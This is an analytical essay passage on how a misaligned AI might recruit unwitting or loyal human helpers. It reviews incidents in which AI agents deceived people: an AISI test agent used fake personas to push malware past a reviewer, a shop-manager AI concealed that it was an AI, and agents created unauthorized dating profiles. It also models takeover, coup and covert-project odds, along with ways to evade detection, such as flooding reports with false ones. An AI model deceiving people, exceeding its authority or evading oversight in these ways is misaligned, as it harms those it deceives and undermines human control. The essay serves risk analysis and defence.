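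Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, saw the proposal and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent altered the code to look harmless and argued with him. It then used a second invented person, supposedly an ordinary user of the software, who claimed to have reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and with two people apparently against him, he began to doubt his judgement. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from Claude, another Anthropic model, and confirmed that it contained malware. The maintainer rejected the change.

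The second account faked the kind of vouching that criminals and militants rely on. This was easy because nobody expected to meet the person behind the account, and it nearly convinced a careful reader. Demir settled the matter by testing the code, so he didn't have to decide whom to trust. Many unwitting helpers couldn't make a similar check. A courier with a sealed parcel, for example, has only the sender's word for what is inside.

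The agent was also trying to use the maintainer's authority, since only the maintainer could approve the change. But it needed only one approval, which the maintainer could have given in good faith, so it didn't need a loyal accomplice.

Agents in different runs cooperated too. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found these instructions and used them. This is some evidence that copies of an AI can work together without arranging it beforehand. But they all had the same task, so it doesn't show what they would do if their interests differed.

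### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could see the most the models could do. The public doesn't use the models under these conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise by the intended route. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people, because AISI hadn't thought it necessary.

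The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in these circumstances. AISI agrees that its own choices partly enabled them, but says it didn't expect anything so severe. It also says some agents behaved this way even when they had correct instructions. The open internet connection let the agents reach real people, but it doesn't explain why they deceived them. AISI says the deception was a by-product of the agents' persistence in looking for a way through a hard exercise.

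AISI can't say whether the agents knew that the people were real. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes thought they were acting in the real world and sometimes still inside the test. This matters for judging the model's intentions, but Demir faced the same arguments either way.

The 10 runs out of 122 also can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and the other runs contained only a few related actions.

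AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. According to the technical report that Willison quotes, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious outsider was testing its code. Someone less careful might have run the code on their own computer. AISI's security team didn't notice the unusual traffic until 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

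### Other agents and their instructions

Agents have also enlisted people in ordinary business. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI performs in real jobs, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an AI called Luna in charge. Moneywise reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and one instruction, to make a profit. Andon Labs staff still approve large purchases.

Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one 5-to-15-minute call. It didn't always tell them it was an AI unless they asked, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, and it explained that telling them "would confuse candidates". Luna later recommended firing one worker, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in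 the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists a report that Luna had also lied, watched its staff and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan.

The workers' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so they didn't have to trust Luna to pay them. Someone working for a misaligned AI would have no such guarantee unless the AI had a real company to employ people through.

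Some agents have contacted people without their users' knowledge. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenClaw, an AI assistant, created dating profiles and talked to other people through them. At least one profile used a real person's photographs without permission. Krook mentions another agent that published a personal attack on a programmer after he rejected its code. The programmer took this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

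| Case | What the agent wanted from people | Who gave the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Beer at a convention | A delivery | The agent was helping to run the event and placed the order itself |
| Shop in San Francisco | Staff | Andon Labs set the goal, and Luna chose whom to hire |
| Dating profiles | Conversation | Users had set up the agents, but some hadn't known about the profiles |
| Attack on a programmer | Acceptance of its code | Krook says the agent acted by itself, though the account comes from its target |
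| AISI's test | Approval of malicious code | AISI set the exercise, but nobody told the agent to deceive anyone |

In most of these cases, a person or company had given the agent a legitimate goal, and the agent then chose how to involve other people. None of the cases shows an AI recruiting people for a long-term aim of its own, and the posts on RentAHuman don't clearly show this either. An account named "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote "I need a body", but a person could have written that as a joke. According to JURIST, the agents on the site usually work for a company or a developer.

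The list is also bound to be incomplete. If an agent paid someone for a dull errand and nothing went wrong, no one would have a reason to report it.

### Help without loyalty

These cases suggest that unwitting helpers are easy to find. Many people applied for odd jobs from employers they couldn't identify, and some accepted work in a shop after a short call with an AI. Getting the work done was harder, and deceiving someone who could check what they were told was hardest.

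But no one in these cases had to keep an AI's secret against their own interests. The closest example on RentAHuman was a post seeking someone to pose as a software engineer in job interviews and daily meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". It was submitted through the ordinary website, so a person probably wrote it, and it is unclear whether anyone took the job or kept quiet about it.

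An older case involved much stronger feelings. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, his Replika companion, that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called his plan wise and told him he could do it. Police caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was partly why Chail went ahead. Chail took an enormous risk, but the plan was his own, and he had a mental illness. The chatbot only agreed with him, and it had no aim for him to serve or secret for him to keep.

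Luna's staff have worked with an AI for longer than anyone else in these cases, but they don't seem especially devoted to it. Felix Johnson, one of the first people it hired, told NBC News that he was "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised" by his interview. Another worker said in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* that this was the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his boss was "a damn near non-entity". Both spoke freely to journalists, but Luna had given them no reason to keep quiet.

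## What the trust problem changes in scenarios of AI catastrophe

An AI that only needed people to move parcels could hide its aim from them, but other scenarios require helpers who know more and stay involved longer. The table compares five kinds of scenario. Its numbers are rough judgements, meant only to show differences of scale.

| Scenario | Grade of involvement | How many people | For how long | What one defector could reveal |
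|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small physical errands | Unwitting helpers, or hired strangers if the task looks illegal | 1 to 20 | Hours or days each | An address, a fee and a false name |
| Long secret technical project | Mostly unwitting staff, plus loyal accomplices if no cover story can hide the purpose | 10 to 100, of whom up to 10 may have to know | 1 to 5 years | The site and the company, and, from an accomplice, the AI's aim |
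| Help from insiders at an AI company | A loyal accomplice, or an unwitting employee who trusts the model | 1 to 5 | Minutes for one approval, months for continuing cover | Which model it is, with logs to prove it |
| A political movement or leader acting for an AI | A leader who knows the aim or trusts the AI, and unwitting followers | A few at the top, thousands or more below | Years | From a follower, almost nothing secret, and from the leader, everything |
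| Takeover with robots and software alone | Unwitting workers at first, then nobody | Thousands to millions, falling to none | Until robots can build and repair each other | A machine's odd behaviour, but no plot |

### What each scenario asks of people

The need for trust would hardly slow an AI that needed people to run errands, because it could replace any courier who reported it. Unreliable work is a bigger obstacle, and errands alone rarely cause a catastrophe. Errands matter most when software can do everything except one small step, such as switching a disconnected server back on.

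Most of the staff on a long technical project can work without knowing its purpose. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and most of them learned its purpose only when the United States used one in August 1945. But the physicists who designed the bombs had to know, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The leak didn't stop the project, because the Soviet government wanted to copy the bomb and had no reason to expose it. By contrast, someone who reported a misaligned AI would usually be telling people who wanted to stop it.

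Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, ran a secret weapons programme without state backing. Its chemists made nerve gas, which members released in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Neighbours of the sect's compound had complained about fumes months earlier, but the police were still preparing a raid when the attack happened. A private group can therefore finish such a project despite visible warning signs. But Aum's chemists were believers who had given up ordinary careers for their leader. An AI that hired chemists through a company would have to deceive them about the purpose of their work or find believers of its own.

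An AI company's staff could help a misaligned AI more than almost anyone, for example by switching off a monitor or copying the model to outside computers. They would also be the most dangerous people to ask, because an engineer who refused could report the model, and the company could check its logs that day. The developers might also have invented the engineer. If they showed the model 999 invented employees for every real one who might help, and it couldn't tell them apart, only one sympathetic reply in a thousand would come from a real person. But the developers would have to make the invented staff convincing, and a model that met many of them in training might learn to wait before asking anyone for help.

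The AI wouldn't need a loyal insider for anything an employee would do in good faith. Engineers who rely on a model to write code may approve a change they don't fully understand, as the software maintainer in AISI's test might have done. The AI's need for people it can trust protects a company only against requests that would alarm an honest employee, so a company whose staff stop reading what they approve loses much of that protection.

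A political leader could put thousands of people to work for an AI without any of them having to trust it. His followers would obey him for their usual reasons, and a follower who defected could reveal little beyond his orders. Keeping the AI's role secret would depend on the leader and perhaps a few aides who saw how he made decisions. He might keep the secret well, because admitting that an AI directed him could end his career. But once in power he could turn on the AI, so it might prefer a leader who believed it was only advising him.

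If robots and software could do everything, a misaligned AI would not need anyone's loyalty. People would have to build and repair the first robots, but only as an ordinary job. A factory worker might report a robot that behaved oddly, but she couldn't betray a plan that nobody had told her about. Informants have exposed many human plots, but this one would have no informants, so people would have to find the danger by inspecting the machines and the models that run them.

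### A secret project in numbers

The technical project is the hardest of these to judge, because it mixes people who know the aim with people who don't. Suppose an AI sets up a company that needs 24 people for two years, and four of them have to know what they are building and for whom. All the rates here are invented. One in four people accepts when asked to be an accomplice, so the AI has to ask 16 people to recruit those four. Each request has a 2.5 percent chance of exposing the project, because 5 percent of the people asked report it and investigators trace half of the reports. Each year, each of the four accomplices has a 5 percent chance of exposing the project, and each of the 20 unwitting workers has a 1 percent chance.

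The chance of getting through two years is then 0.975^16 × 0.95^8 × 0.99^40, or 0.67 × 0.66 × 0.67, which is about 30 percent. The exponent 8 is four accomplices times two years, and 40 is twenty workers times two years. Even if the project gets through both years, it could still fail for technical reasons. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Better for the AI | Worse for the AI |
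|---|---|---|---|
| People who must know the aim, out of 24 | 4 | None: 62% | All 24: under 1% |
| People who accept when asked | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2: 36% | 1 in 20: 6% |
| Chance that a request exposes the project | 2.5% | 0.5%: 41% | 10%: 8% |
| Yearly chance that an accomplice exposes it | 5% | 0.02%: 45% | 20%: 7% |
| Yearly chance that an unwitting worker exposes it | 1% | 0.1%: 43% | 5%: 6% |
| Length of the project | 2 years | 6 months: 54% | 5 years: 9% |

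The answer depends most on how many people must know the aim. The range in the table is extreme, but smaller changes matter too. The chance falls from 51 percent with one accomplice to 14 percent with eight. For each accomplice, the AI must make an average of four risky requests, followed by two years in which he might talk. A good cover story would therefore help this AI more than having more loyal accomplices. Anyone estimating the risk of such a project would need to know how much of the work a competent engineer could do without realising what it was for.

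The calculation also assumes that one exposure ends the whole effort. An AI with enough money for three separate projects would have a 65 percent chance that at least one survived, if investigators who found one didn't look for the others. Investigators would have more reason to look if an accomplice had told them about the AI.

### When the workers are AIs

People planning a coup have much the same problem as an AI recruiting humans, since anyone they ask for support may refuse or inform on them. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI workers could remove this problem. The report considers systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking.

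Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same, so few people attempt a coup. If robots that obeyed one person replaced the soldiers, that person would no longer have to persuade anyone. The robots wouldn't need to replace the whole army either, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

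A head of state might get such robots openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy them in a hurry during a dispute with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. The head of an AI company could act more covertly, by replacing its researchers with obedient AIs and ordering them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until some of them controlled military equipment. No human employee would have to know, so none could blow the whistle. A small group with far stronger AI than anyone else could also hack the army's robots or build its own weapons.

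Suppose that a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and that each has a 1 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If the soldiers are replaced with 1,000 copies of one AI model that has the same 1 percent chance of refusing, the copies will probably all make the same choice. If they do, the chance that none refuses is 99 percent. A real coup can survive some refusals, but a plotter who uses the copies no longer depends on a thousand people who each decide separately.

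A human leader with AI workers has a legal identity, an office and people who already obey him. An AI with human workers lacks these but has almost unlimited labour. The leader can also test one AI and then copy it, whereas the AI has to judge each person separately. But he can't be sure whom his AI workers serve. If they were secretly loyal to their developer, or had aims of their own, they could all betray him at once.

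Forethought suggests that people might attempt a coup with AIs that they wrongly believed to be on their side, and that the coup might succeed for a time before the AIs seized power themselves. The coup's leader would then be unwittingly helping a misaligned AI. The AI would never have to reveal its aim to him, promise him a reward or ask him to keep quiet, because he would already be hiding his own plot. It would therefore avoid nearly all the difficulties that criminals and militants have with recruits.

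The scenario depends on armies and governments handing much of their work to AIs far more capable than those of April 2025, when Forethought published its report. People would see at least the public part of this handover, and a plotter would still need human soldiers until it had gone far enough. Developers could also train the AIs to refuse illegal orders, and because copies behave alike, one good training decision could protect a whole army. But the AIs would then have to judge which orders were illegal, and Forethought expects that people may be reluctant to trust them with this. If the AIs were misaligned, they might use that discretion to refuse lawful orders, including an order to shut down.

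Forethought recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers. How much this helps depends on how much force a coup needs. Suppose three suppliers' systems each have a 50% chance of obeying a plotter. If he needs all three, he succeeds one time in eight, but if he needs only one, he succeeds seven times in eight. Forethought's other rule, that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, therefore seems more important than the number of suppliers.

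### How long the need for people will last

Robots are starting to do some of the physical work that an AI would otherwise need people for. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96 percent of the time. The company hasn't disclosed how many attempts the robot made or how long they took, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). If the 96 percent refers to single brackets, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

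General-purpose language models can also control robots, though their performance varies much more from task to task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised ten tasks five times each, then tried every task in ten new scenes, keeping only its own notes and code from practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor and at playing a melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

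Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. An AI that took over a robot might therefore also need suitable control software.

Robots have improved very fast in recent months. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control software, tracks results on five tests. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground calculates that if this pace holds, the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain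 unsolved. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of another test says he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks "at least six".

An AI would also need robots in the right places, and companies are introducing them slowly. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports a plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years, if trials succeed. Guyot (2026), in *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes*, reports that Volvo is training humanoids at its Belgian factory and wants them in production by mid-2027. Cotra's halfway stage, in which a few thousand people help the machines, assumed millions of robots. Supplying one million would take a thousand deals the size of GXO's. Politics may slow the supply further. Many robot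 bodies come from China, and the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

A robot can't grow suspicious, ask for more money or make a deal with a prosecutor. But its owner may keep everything its cameras record, and its maker can change its software. The model controlling it may also refuse dangerous instructions. Google DeepMind has written hundreds of prompts that disguise such instructions as normal requests to robots. 凤凰网 reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for an earlier robotics model. Someone who could keep trying new wordings might still find one that worked.

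Robots will probably first replace the helpers an AI has to trust least. A robot may soon be able to carry a courier's parcel, at least inside a warehouse, but it can't open a bank account or give orders to a ministry. So for some years robots may replace only the people who are easiest to find, and the AI would still need those who are hardest to trust until it had enough robots to take or build what it needed without anyone's permission. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon robots could sustain themselves, and the results from late 2026 fit either view.

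### Making people riskier to approach

As long as an AI needs people, governments and companies can make it more dangerous for the AI to approach potential recruits. In the secret project example, doubling all three exposure rates would cut the project's chance of survival from 30 to 8 percent.

A person who receives a strange offer from an AI may not know whom to tell. The police might not understand the report, and the AI's developer might file it with routine complaints about chatbots. A single reporting service could pass each report to the right developer, who could compare it with the AI's logs.

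Most of the reports would be mistaken, however. Suppose that 100 people a year receive a real approach and half of them report it, while 100,000 others report a joke, a role-play, an ordinary scam or a delusion. Only about one report in 2,000 would be genuine. If an automatic check of the logs dismissed 99 percent of the mistaken reports and kept 90 percent of the genuine ones, staff would have 1,045 left to read, 45 of them genuine. Staff could read that many, but the check would involve searching private conversations. It would also fail for an AI that ran on its own hardware and left no logs with a developer. And a misaligned AI could bury the genuine reports by sending thousands of false ones.

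Immunity from prosecution would encourage people who had already broken the law for an AI to report it, and they would know more than people who had refused to help it. Leniency and rewards both worked against cartels in laboratory experiments, but rewards would also attract fraud. People might coax a chatbot into playing a conspirator and then claim a reward, or do several jobs for an AI, keep its payments and then collect a reward for confessing. A government could pay only for evidence that developers had confirmed, and could refuse immunity for serious violence, but each condition would give frightened helpers another reason to doubt that they would receive immunity or a reward.

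A law could require AI employers to label themselves as AIs, but a misaligned AI would ignore it, so the law would achieve little unless marketplaces verified who was paying. Verification would force the AI to find a person willing to register on its behalf. That person would usually be a hired stranger who knew enough to confess, whereas the AI had previously needed only couriers who knew nothing. Honest users would lose privacy, and people without documents would lose access to the marketplaces. The label would also become less useful as lawful AI agents hired more people, because workers who saw it every day would stop noticing it.

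Marketplaces could also screen the tasks themselves, as a study of RentAHuman did with a few simple rules. When the threat is rare, however, most of the posts a filter stops will be honest. If ten posts in 100,000 come from a misaligned AI, and a filter catches half of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest, it stops five dangerous posts and about 1,000 honest ones. Holding flagged posts until a person has checked them would do less harm than deleting them, though workers who needed the money would have to wait. This kind of filter would also miss a plan made up entirely of lawful, ordinary tasks.

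Investigators might notice such a plan if platforms shared their reports. Suppose that an AI makes 100 approaches, spread evenly over ten platforms, that each approach has a 5 percent chance of being reported, and that investigators act once they have connected three reports. If each platform sees only its own reports, there is an 11 percent chance that at least one platform will receive three or more. If the platforms pool their reports, the chance of reaching three is 88 percent. The second figure assumes that investigators can recognise the same employer behind ten false names, which may be the hardest part.

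The pooled records would contain unproven accusations. Three mistaken reports could shut an honest person out of every platform, and a government could search the same records for people who had hired strangers to help with a protest. The platforms could delete old reports and let people contest those about themselves, but telling suspects about reports would also warn a misaligned AI. An AI that learned how the system worked could file false reports against the people most likely to expose it.
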